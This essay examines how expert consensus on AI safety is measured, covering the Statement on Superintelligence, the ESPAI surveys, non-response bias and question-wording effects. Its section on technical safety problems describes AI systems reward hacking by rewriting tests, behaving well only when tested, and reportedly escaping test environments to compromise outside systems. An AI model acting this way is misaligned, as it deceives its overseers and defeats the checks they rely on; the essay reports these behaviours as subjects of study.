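# Measuring expert consensus on AI safety and deciding when a safety problem is solved

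## Why expert agreement on AI safety is measured, and the terms needed

Expert consensus on AI safety is the degree to which specialists agree about how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is and whether anyone knows how to keep it under control. Researchers estimate it through expert elicitation, which is any structured procedure for obtaining specialists' judgements on a question that data alone do not settle. Surveys are the most familiar kind. Others include panels that answer in several rounds and tournaments in which people forecast future events for a score. The results matter outside research because campaigners now want some decisions about AI to depend on expert consensus.

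The most prominent example is the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technology. On 22 October 2025, Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* reported that a group of scientists and public figures had called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories want its development prohibited until two conditions are met. The first is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and the second is strong support from the public.

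The Future of Life Institute gives two totals for the signatures, 71,390 on the Statement's own site and 134,015 in its list of open letters. Neither total is evidence about the first condition. A petition counts the people who signed it but not those who read it and declined, and these signatories include actors, clergy and a duke as well as AI researchers. They also share a view about policy, whereas the consensus they ask for would be about a technical matter. They ask for that consensus because they think it does not exist yet.

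If a government adopted the sentence as law, an official would eventually have to decide whether broad scientific consensus existed. The Statement does not specify whose opinion counts, what share of those people must agree for the consensus to be broad, or what question to ask them. It also does not define "safely and controllably", which the official would need in order to know what the experts are meant to agree about.

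The signatories differ widely on how safe superintelligence must be before the prohibition is lifted. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes several of them. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, wants systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher, describes the proposal as a requirement for "adequate safety measures". This is a weaker standard, since a car can meet it and still be capable of harming people. The actor Stephen Fry thinks that superintelligence would by definition be a power people could neither understand nor control. If so, the condition can never be met and the prohibition is permanent. Zeng Yi, a Chinese AI expert whose remarks Pekingnology transcribed, wants superintelligence to be "safe enough not to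 bring catastrophic risk", and thinks that nobody yet has the evidence or a workable method for that.

The institute's opinion poll has been reported in two ways. In Hardin's account, 64% of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. A commenter under the forum post by plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*, says the same 64% want no superhuman AI "until it is proven". Agreement differs from proof because experts can agree on something false, and a sound proof can exist that most of them have not read.

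One can reply that a public appeal doesn't need this much precision. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), collects the arguments of the first days. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected in particular to "until proven safe" because he could not see how research would proceed under it. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour rules are far easier to put into practice. Tegmark's comparison seems right about how a ban begins but weaker about how this one ends, because a legislature can settle who counts as a child by choosing an age, while someone has to find out whether experts agree.

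Two American bills avoid the difficulty by leaving the test out. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* quotes the Statement's consensus clause in its findings, but its moratorium on building data centres ends when Congress passes laws with certain safeguards and expressly terminates it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, proposes an outright ban and confines experts to an advisory board for a new federal agency. The consensus condition has survived mainly in documents with no legal force. The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) describes a coalition's manifesto that repeats it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sketches a treaty led by the United States and China. Its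 restrictions might end once there is, among other things, an alignment research field with a years-long record of success and "an established consensus" that the field's methods work on superintelligence. The paper leaves the exact conditions open.

### What a technical safety problem is

Much of what experts would have to agree on concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend, including when it is highly capable. Alignment is difficult because of how people build these systems. A programmer writes ordinary software line by line and can look for the line that caused a fault. With a modern AI model, an automated process called training adjusts hundreds of billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs score well. The model's behaviour depends on all the weights together, and, as Scher and colleagues point out,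 nobody can set them by hand to give the model a particular goal.

A technical safety problem is a way such a system can depart from what its developers want, and which they cannot reliably fix. Three examples follow.

In one common kind of training, software scores the system's attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. This score, called the reward, only approximates what the developer wants. For example, a system that has to repair a faulty program might get a point for every test the program passes. It can get full marks by repairing the program or by rewriting the tests so that anything passes. If rewriting the tests is easier, training may well reinforce that. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Scher and colleagues note that current models still do it despite their developers' best efforts. Blocking each trick as it turns up may not solve the problem, because developers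 only block the tricks somebody noticed. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports research by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, suggesting that as models become more capable, their cheating on tasks could become harder to detect.

A system may also behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen designed its diesel cars to do this, with software that recognised the laboratory driving cycle and ran the full emission controls only then. An AI model can develop similar behaviour without anyone programming it. If tests look different from ordinary use and training rewards good behaviour in tests, the model can learn to behave well only under test conditions. A clean test record would then be accurate, but the developer could infer very little from it about the model's behaviour after release.

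The remaining example is a system whose reasoning nobody can check. A model might propose a fifty-thousand-line change to a bank's software and attach a clear explanation. The change is too long for a person to audit in the time available, and the explanation may not match the computation that produced it. Researchers can't yet settle this by inspecting the model's internals. Scher and colleagues write that researchers can sometimes find patterns in a model that are associated with particular inputs or outputs, but that no one can say with any certainty why a model made a given choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training.

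Some of the dangers of AI are not alignment problems. A perfectly obedient system could help someone build a weapon, put large numbers of people out of work or give one company enormous power. Scher and colleagues treat these as separate problems that would need attention even if alignment were solved quickly, but Bengio's standard explicitly covers malicious use as well as misalignment. So two experts could agree completely about the state of alignment research and still disagree about whether superintelligence would be safe, because only one of them uses "safe" to cover misuse.

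Opinions also differ on whether the alignment problem can be solved. An opinion piece in Scientific American, based on work by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, concludes that it can't, because nobody can understand how AI works or predict what it will do. In 2023, OpenAI set itself the goal of solving the problem for superintelligence within four years.

### Four things people call consensus

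When someone reports that experts have reached a consensus, they may mean any of these:

1. **Majority.** Most of the experts hold the same view. This needs a consensus threshold, the share at which one declares agreement, and 51% and 95% are both candidates.
2. **Stable average.** The group's average answer has stopped moving from one round of questions to the next.
3. **Agreed text.** A drafting group has accepted one form of words, as the writers of the International AI Safety Report do.
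4. **No competent objector.** Nobody who understands the matter still disputes the claim.

A group can easily satisfy some of these while failing others. Suppose ten researchers each estimate the chance that a certain method would fail to control a superintelligent system. In January, five say 10% and five say 60%, so the average is 35%. By June, after discussing it, the optimists have moved down to 5% and the pessimists up to 65%. The average is still 35%, so anyone who tracked only the average would report that opinion had settled, even though the two camps have moved further apart and none of the ten believes the figure. If all ten also signed a paragraph stating that the method deserves more testing, they would have a stable average and an agreed text, but no majority on whether the method is more likely than not to fail.

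Suppose nine of ten researchers think a safety method works, and the tenth has built a small system on which it breaks. Most people would call a 90% majority broad agreement. For safety, it makes sense to examine the tenth researcher's system, but a head count gives no reason to do so. Giving every dissenter a veto doesn't work either, because someone will object on almost any question. A standard that gives a veto only to competent dissenters therefore depends on how "competent" is defined.

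A recent dispute is similar. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that on 13 October 2026, scientists from 34 countries signed an open letter in favour of international containment standards for AI systems able to carry out cyberattacks. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed, but Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, did not. The letter followed incidents in which AI models got out of inadequately secured test environments and compromised outside systems. LeCun has argued that these incidents primarily reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI. Many eminent researchers therefore agreed on a text to which a clearly competent researcher objected, and the list of signatories doesn't show what most of the field thinks.

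Writers on the subject move between these senses with little warning. Scher and colleagues claim "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophic outcomes from misaligned AI are a significant threat that should be addressed. In the same passage they cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at everything. The two statements are compatible, because someone who puts the chance at only 3% may well want the threat addressed. But 38% is not a majority, and the survey measured a different proposition from the claimed consensus.

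Tegmark seems to have another meaning in mind. In a debate with Ball, published by The Cognitive Revolution as *Superintelligence*, he compares the Statement's condition with the approval of medicines, where the company runs trials and measures harms and benefits, and then independent experts "who don't have money on the line" decide whether the product is a net good. Under this reading a small appointed panel decides, which is much closer to an agreed text than to a poll of the field. This may be more workable, but most readers would not take "broad scientific consensus" to mean this, and a panel could approve a system that most researchers in the field thought unsafe.

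### Why AI safety is a hard case

Medicine and aviation rely on expert judgement too, and manage. Several features of AI make the same approach harder to apply.

The systems of most concern do not exist yet. Some critics consider that enough to reject a ban; the subtitle of Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* is that you can't ban something that doesn't exist. Ball argues in the debate that learning whether superintelligence is safe requires building at least large parts of it and studying them in a constrained setting. He concludes that a prohibition would block the research that could justify lifting it, or leave that research to a single sanctioned group. Scher and colleagues take a similar view of the evidence but draw the opposite conclusion. They expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure,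 so they want to stop before building them. Until such systems exist, experts are extrapolating from present models to future ones, and they can disagree in good faith about how far the extrapolation holds.

Experts may not be picturing the same system. The Statement describes superintelligence as far outperforming all humans at essentially everything. Sanders and Casar's definition sets a much lower threshold, including any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. According to Mondaq, a private member's bill in the UK Parliament defines superintelligence by its capacity to damage national security by neutralising or circumventing human authorities. An expert could reasonably think that a system meeting one of these definitions is controllable and a system meeting another is not, so an answer about one cannot simply be treated as an answer about the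 others.

Failures may also be rare. If a model does something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks, a tester who runs 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but a service that handles a million tasks a day would see the failure about a hundred times daily. Ball observes that aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for positive evidence about components, such as the alloy in a turbine blade, rather than proof that its plane will never crash. Tegmark replies that the government ultimately wants a high-level figure, the average number of flight hours before a failure. Both are describing an industry with a vast number of flight hours behind it, while superintelligence has no comparable record.

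Many of the people who know most about these systems work for the firms that sell them. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. These warnings show that employees do not always play down the danger, but salaries and shares can still affect which risks they dwell on and which remedies seem reasonable to them. Tegmark's rule would keep company employees off the approving panel, which would also exclude people who have worked with the companies' unreleased models.

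Anyone who wants a decision to wait on expert agreement still has to answer two questions. The first is how to measure what experts think, which includes choosing whom to ask, wording the questions, and revising, scoring and combining the answers. The second is what would justify experts, or anyone else, in saying that a safety problem is solved, since even a flawless survey would show only what experts believe.

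## Who is counted as an expert

A survey of experts starts with a list of people to ask, called the sampling frame. Anyone missing from it has no influence on the result. The organisers invite the people on the list, collect answers from those who reply, and discard replies from people who don't qualify. A published figure such as "51% of AI researchers" is a percentage of only the people whose replies remain.

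The best-documented case is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the source of the 38% figure that Scher and colleagues cite. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and campaigners rely on it heavily. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher put the median view of the surveyed researchers at "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", but the survey's question also covered permanent disempowerment short of extinction. Even with that correction, the estimate applies to AI researchers in general only if the respondents resemble them.

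### How ESPAI builds its sample

Since 2023, AI Impacts has written to every author it could find contact details for who published at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the journal JMLR. The 2022 edition used only NeurIPS and ICML. Under this rule, nobody at AI Impacts has to judge whether a researcher is eminent or sensible enough to be asked, but a student who ran one experiment for one paper counts as much as a professor who has led a laboratory for twenty years.

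According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The organisers left it out deliberately, because an email about human extinction would probably attract people who already worry about it. They also announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid respondents $50, which gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part.

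In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 replied. It gives the response rate as 15%, counting anyone who answered at least one question; 14% reached the last question. It sent out the next survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports that the organisers invited 19,874 people who had published at the six venues in 2023. They received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

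That last step removed 23% of the replies. Presumably many of the people who never replied were also on the list by mistake. If the share was the same among them, about 15,300 invitations went to eligible researchers, and their response rate was still about 10%. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the notice on the project's own site, calls the 2024 edition the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the same page gives 2,778 respondents for the year before.

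A response rate of 10% is fairly normal for a survey of this kind. AI Impacts cites Hamilton's (2003) analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26%, but about 10% could be expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, from University College London, had a response rate of 4%. We can't tell from these rates whether the people who answered are typical.

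### The nine in ten who did not answer

The usual complaint about ESPAI is non-response bias, which arises when people who answer a survey hold different opinions from those who don't. Researchers who worry about AI catastrophe may be more likely to reply than those who dismiss the idea. Some of the suspicion is about who runs the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the survey alongside effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's existence, and reports critics who think this preoccupation distracts from present harms such as discrimination.

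In the 2024 edition, 51% of respondents put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more, but because of non-response, the share among everyone invited could be very different. If 1,000 people were invited and 100 replied, 51 of the respondents would hold this view. The share among all 1,000 could then be anywhere from 5.1%, if none of the other 900 held it, to 95.1%, if all of them did.

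If a fraction *r* of the people invited respond, and a fraction *p* of the respondents hold some view, the share among everyone invited lies between *rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*). The gap between these limits is 1 − *r*, so it depends only on the response rate, and here it is 90 percentage points. The conventional margin of error for the 1,489 people who answered this question in 2024 would be about 2.5 points either way, but that calculation treats them as a random sample of everyone invited. The London survey had far more respondents than ESPAI's 2024 edition, but its response rate was 4%, so its worst-case range is 96 points wide.

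Nobody believes that the 900 non-respondents are unanimous, so it is more useful to ask how much their views would have to differ from the respondents' to change the result. For the overall share who see a serious risk to fall to 25%, only about 22% of the non-respondents could see one, compared with 51% of the respondents. For it to fall to 10%, only about 5% of the non-respondents could. But the overall share drops below half if slightly fewer than half of the non-respondents see a serious risk. So the claim that a substantial minority of these researchers see a serious risk holds even if non-response bias is large, but a very small bias could make it false that most of them do.

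AI Impacts has several replies to the charge, of varying strength. One version of the complaint, that unconcerned people start the survey and give up when they reach the questions about extinction, is almost certainly wrong. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the final page, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts also calculated that the median answer on extinction would still be 5% if everyone who left or skipped had been among the least worried.

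The questions also can't have put off many people before they began. Only about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Roughly 3,000 people answered at least one question in 2023, so about 500 of the roughly 17,000 people who didn't respond had seen the questions. The rest never saw them, so if their opinions kept them away, they must have been reacting to the invitation or to the people who sent it.

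There is also some weak evidence on the senders. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. All the combinations got similar response rates, 8–9% before most of the reminders. She says this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

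AI Impacts' main reply is based on respondents who had hardly thought about the subject. The survey asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. In 2023, the median risk estimate among those who answered "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") or "a little" (it had come up in conversation a few times) was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. People who have barely considered a problem are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because they are worried about it, so committed safety advocates can't be the reason the median was 5%.

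This is a good argument against one kind of bias, but a weaker one against others. Some researchers may decline because they dislike speculating about the future. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, recalls that the academics at a 2017 meeting in Asilomar were averse to such speculation because earlier generations had damaged the field's reputation by promising too much. The author thinks academics are still a bit more cautious about it than others. Someone with this attitude could easily ignore an email about "the future of AI progress", even if it carefully avoids the word "risk". It is hard to say whether such people would give low numbers or refuse to give any.

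Comparing the people who answered with those who did not gives some idea of how much they might differ. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed paper on the 2023 edition by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that most groups responded at similar rates. AI Impacts describes two exceptions. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower participation would make the published figure too low.

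Suppose opinion affected participation as strongly as gender did, with one side responding at 66% of the other side's rate. The true share behind the 51% figure would then be about 41% if unworried people were less likely to respond, or about 61% if worried people were. This is an assumption, and opinion could affect participation in a survey about AI more than gender does. Still, 41–61% seems a much more realistic range than 5–95%.

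In 2024, AI Impacts also gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined, and twelve used it. Two said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. AI Impacts guesses that such motives could account for about 10% of non-respondents at most. If that many had declined for this reason, and all of them would have put the risk below 10%, the 51% would fall to about 46%. But twelve volunteers are far too few to support a figure for 18,000 people.

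AI Impacts suggests a better test, which is to pay some respondents much more than $50 and estimate the effect. If a large payment to a random part of the list raised the response rate in that group from 10% to 40%, and the share stayed at 51%, the worst-case range would shrink to 20–80%. More importantly, the organisers would have learned that many reluctant people answered like the willing ones.

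Such a test would also help compare results across years. Between the 2023 and 2024 editions, the response rate fell from 15% to 10%, while the median answer to the general question on extinction and disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%. Researchers probably became more worried, but part of the rise could come from a change in who replied.

### Who is missing from the list

Even if everyone invited had answered, ESPAI would cover only people who published at six venues. Portfolio reports that the organisers think researchers at frontier AI companies, the firms building the most capable models, are probably underrepresented because these companies have published less and less at those venues in recent years. The survey may therefore have the most difficulty reaching the people who know the newest systems best.

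Adding employees of frontier companies to the survey would change the headline figure only slightly. If 51% of a list of 20,000 authors hold the view, adding 1,000 employees who all agree would raise the share to about 53%. By omitting these employees, the survey mostly loses their knowledge of unreleased models, which a head count wouldn't show even if they were on the list.

The opinions of AI company employees reach the public mainly through individuals who decide to speak. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports a warning from Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic and also worked at OpenAI. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their work could wipe out humanity before 2030. Coxon's account of what his colleagues say is worth hearing, but his claim is about thousands of people, and nobody surveyed a representative sample of them. Employees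 who think the danger is negligible have little reason to say so publicly, and those who are frightened may stay quiet to keep their jobs.

Panels chosen by hand can have the same gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study organised from MIT with a panel of 272 experts, gives the type of employer for 227 of them. Of these, 102 worked at universities and 9 at frontier AI companies. Of the 211 members listed by region, 17 were in Asia.

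Surveys of alignment researchers instead sample people who work on the problem itself. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent a survey to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. The response rate of 38% was nearly four times that of ESPAI's latest edition, which narrows the worst-case range to about 62 points. But that range applies only to the group of 117, most of whom had chosen their work because they thought the risk was serious, and this selection bias would remain even if everyone had replied.

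In 2024 AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. It circulated the survey openly, so nobody knows how many eligible people saw it and didn't answer, and neither the response rate nor the worst-case range can be calculated. Both surveys are now mainly of historical interest, because they record what part of a small community thought before most of the systems now causing alarm existed.

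The technology site Cybernews used a looser rule than ESPAI's when it surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that they had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning, including preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century at 10% or higher, which is not far from the ESPAI result despite the looser rule. However, even for a random sample of 103 people, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way.

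The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the highest estimates, 60–80%, came from three professors of mathematics at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg. Others thought the risk was low, and some said that nobody knows enough to give a number. The three professors make up 6% of the sample, and including them meant deciding that mathematicians were qualified to answer.

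Surveys of similarly named groups can give quite different results. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), which compares the public with people who work on AI, found that 33% of the practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. It gives a figure of 56% for the experts in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey. The wording may explain some of the difference, since Pew asked specifically about the effect on the United States over twenty years. A reader who saw only one of these figures could easily take it for the opinion of AI experts in general.

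### Whose opinion should count

Even with a better survey method, researchers would still have to decide which group to ask. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, looks at the 2024 ESPAI answers as an outsider. A quarter of respondents put the risk at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. He writes that non-experts can usually trust an expert consensus, but that this field "can't agree on anything". If he is right, an outsider might look for a smaller group whose members know better than the rest.

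The argument for asking machine-learning authors is that they know how these systems work, and are numerous and varied enough in their interests that no single school of thought can dominate. Nor did a belief about catastrophe draw them to the field. But most are not specialists in the subject they are asked about. Only about 10% of ESPAI's respondents in 2023 said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs.

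AI Impacts' best evidence against bias in its survey is that people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else, but it is hard to see why their answers should count as expert opinion. AI Impacts reasonably answers that the survey refutes the once-common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and that a sample of ordinary AI researchers is enough to do so. The organisers themselves call the answers inconsistent and unreliable as forecasts.

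Safety specialists have studied the arguments on both sides and run experiments in which models cheat or deceive, while a researcher who works on image compression may have done neither. In most fields, people would regard this as decisive and ask the specialists. Engineers who study bridge collapses, for example, can point to bridges that fell down, and those cases persuade people who had no prior interest in the subject. Much of AI safety, however, concerns systems that don't exist yet, so someone who finds the arguments unconvincing is likely to work on something else. The specialists who remain would then agree partly because the others left. In ESPAI, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than the rest, which could mean that study increases concern or that concern leads people to study.

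Some people would prefer to ask forecasters, especially superforecasters, who have made unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. Very few AI researchers have a comparable record, and forecasters' careers don't depend on whether AI turns out to be dangerous. But superforecasters earned their records on questions whose answers were known fairly soon. Nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction, and skill at predicting elections may not carry over to a question that depends on how a new kind of machine behaves.

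The case for counting scholars from other fields is that AI would cause harm in specific areas, most of which computer scientists know little about. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* retells a WIRED article that consulted specialists in fields including computer security, biotechnology and economics. One is Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI. She warns that AI models in nuclear operations could cause catastrophic failures, and she objects that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence. Steph Guerra, a biologist at the RAND Corporation, worries that tools for planning experiments could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. An AI researcher who estimates the risk of death from an engineered virus is guessing about the biology, which Guerra is much better placed to judge, though she is probably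 not the right person to judge whether a training method will make a model honest.

The balance between companies and universities in a sample can also change the result, because where people work affects what they think. In the London survey, respondents in the AI industry were somewhat more willing than the British public to let companies train models on any publicly available data (25% against 20%), while academics studying AI agreed with the public (Tech Brew, 2025). That question is more about copyright than safety.

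One way to make progress is to divide the question among groups with different expertise. Researchers who have run a safety method can judge whether it works on present models. Biologists can estimate what an uncontrolled system could do with a laboratory, and forecasters may be good at predicting how soon companies will build systems that current tests cannot assess. Someone would still have to combine these answers into a judgement about superintelligence, and none of the groups has a record of doing that well.

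## How questions are worded, and what researchers answer about solvability

Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. ESPAI gives a good idea of how much, because AI Impacts gives different versions of the same question to randomly chosen parts of its sample. If two random groups of several hundred researchers give very different answers, the questions are almost certainly the reason, since the groups should be alike.

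### Two dates for nearly the same event

In the 2023 edition, 1,714 respondents estimated when the world would reach high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Katja Grace and colleagues' paper on that edition, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, defines HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 respondents estimated the date of "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both groups read the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" and had to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

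If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should also be able to do every occupation, so full automation should become feasible no later than HLMI. Yet respondents put it decades later. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 edition, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 2042 but of full automation only in 2098. In 2023 the dates were 2047 and 2116. Counting from the end of 2024, society would have 18 or 74 years, depending on how the question is worded.

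The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2061 in the 2016 edition to 2042 in the 2024 edition, so the choice between "tasks" and "occupations" shifts the forecast about three times as much as eight years of progress in AI. Most headlines use the earlier date, from the "tasks" question. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* calls its own HLMI figure biased because it leaves out the answers about full automation.

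Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, and list some candidates.

One explanation is that respondents estimated when employers would actually replace people, despite the instruction to disregard deployment. This is an easy mistake to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, makes it too, describing the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But the HLMI question carries the same instruction, so this explanation works only if people overlook it more often when they read about occupations. Perhaps they do, because "occupation" brings to mind employers, unions and licences.

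Respondents may also think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". There is a little evidence against this. The full-automation group also had to name a job likely to be among the last automated, and the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77. If respondents had mainly doubted robots' physical skill, one would expect more electricians and plumbers near the top.

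The order of the questions could matter too. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents said when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of an especially difficult occupation. The HLMI group did none of this first. Full automation isn't reached until the last occupation can be automated, so someone who has just pictured a hard case may well choose a later date than someone who considers "every task" in the abstract. This seems the most plausible explanation, although nobody has tested it.

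Finally, only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so the others may have allowed for wars and similar disasters. A rough calculation suggests that this can't explain much of the gap between the forecasts. In 2023 the combined forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so perhaps 30% by 2037, but only a 10% chance of full automation by 2037. For disruption alone to explain that difference, respondents would have to expect about a two-in-three chance of a disaster derailing AI research within 14 years, which very few people do.

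The two sets of questions differ in all these ways at once, so the existing data cannot separate the causes. An experiment could separate them by giving one random group the HLMI question without the assumption about disruption, another group the HLMI question after the four occupations, and so on. This would use up respondents, and AI Impacts has preferred to keep its questions almost unchanged so that it can compare editions. It has even kept a mistake from an earlier edition, so the HLMI question asks about the next 10, 20 and 40 years, while most of its timing questions ask about 10, 20 and 50.

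The answer format also matters. Half the respondents see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate how many years it will take for HLMI to reach each one. The other half see three periods and estimate the probability of HLMI within each. In 2023, the group estimating years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the group estimating probabilities put it 34 years away, using the same definition. AI Impacts doesn't know which format is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight. The published date of 2047 therefore lies between the two groups' answers of about 2040 and 2057.

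Changing a question's wording does not always change the answers. AI Impacts once asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and some respondents saw a version that included work on bias and fairness among the examples. The addition made no significant difference among the 1,329 people who answered, though it might have been expected to appeal to those who care about present harms. It is hard to predict which wording changes will matter, so survey designers have to test them.

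### Four ways to ask about catastrophe

ESPAI's respondents each answer two questions about outcomes on the scale of extinction. Everyone gets one of these. They assume that HLMI will exist and divide 100% among its possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other has three versions, of which each person sees one. All three ask for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differ in the cause and the period. Grace and colleagues give these results for 2023:

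| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, if HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |
| Extinction or similar, caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or similar, caused by human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extinction or similar, caused by future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

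AI Impacts concludes that the result is robust because the median researcher gives at least 5% under every wording. That's fair, but the estimates are not entirely consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the people who saw the version about control gave answers 3.2 points higher on average, so a campaigner can get a bigger number by quoting that version. With samples of this size, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Presumably naming a mechanism makes the disaster easier to imagine.

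The question that goes to everyone has the opposite problem. Its mean for "extremely bad" outcomes is little more than half that of the general version, even though "extremely bad" includes extinction and other terrible outcomes. The format may be responsible, since anyone who divides 100% among several outcomes has to think about the good ones at the same time.

The time limit made surprisingly little difference. On average, respondents put the risk within 100 years at nearly 90% of the risk for all time. They may believe that almost all the danger falls within those 100 years, or many of them may have paid little attention to the time limit.

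It is also unclear what outcome respondents had in mind. AI Impacts used the broad phrase to cover scenarios that effectively end humanity even if some people survive. It concedes that it doesn't know how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that the share may be low, since some respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments.

Much larger wording effects may be possible. In a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues, college graduates read the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave the risk of extinction from AI as "1 in X". Their answers were almost a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual form. If the effect were as strong among AI researchers, a median of 5% would become roughly 1 in 20 million.

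AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely. A person whose real estimate is one in a million would more naturally type 0% or 1% than 5%. Nobody seems to have replicated the result, and the researchers who have thought most about the subject, and so have presumably come across other small risks, give numbers similar to or slightly higher than the rest. The point about typing is convincing if respondents have an estimate in mind before they read the question, but less so if they make one up on the spot, because the form of the question could then easily determine their answer.

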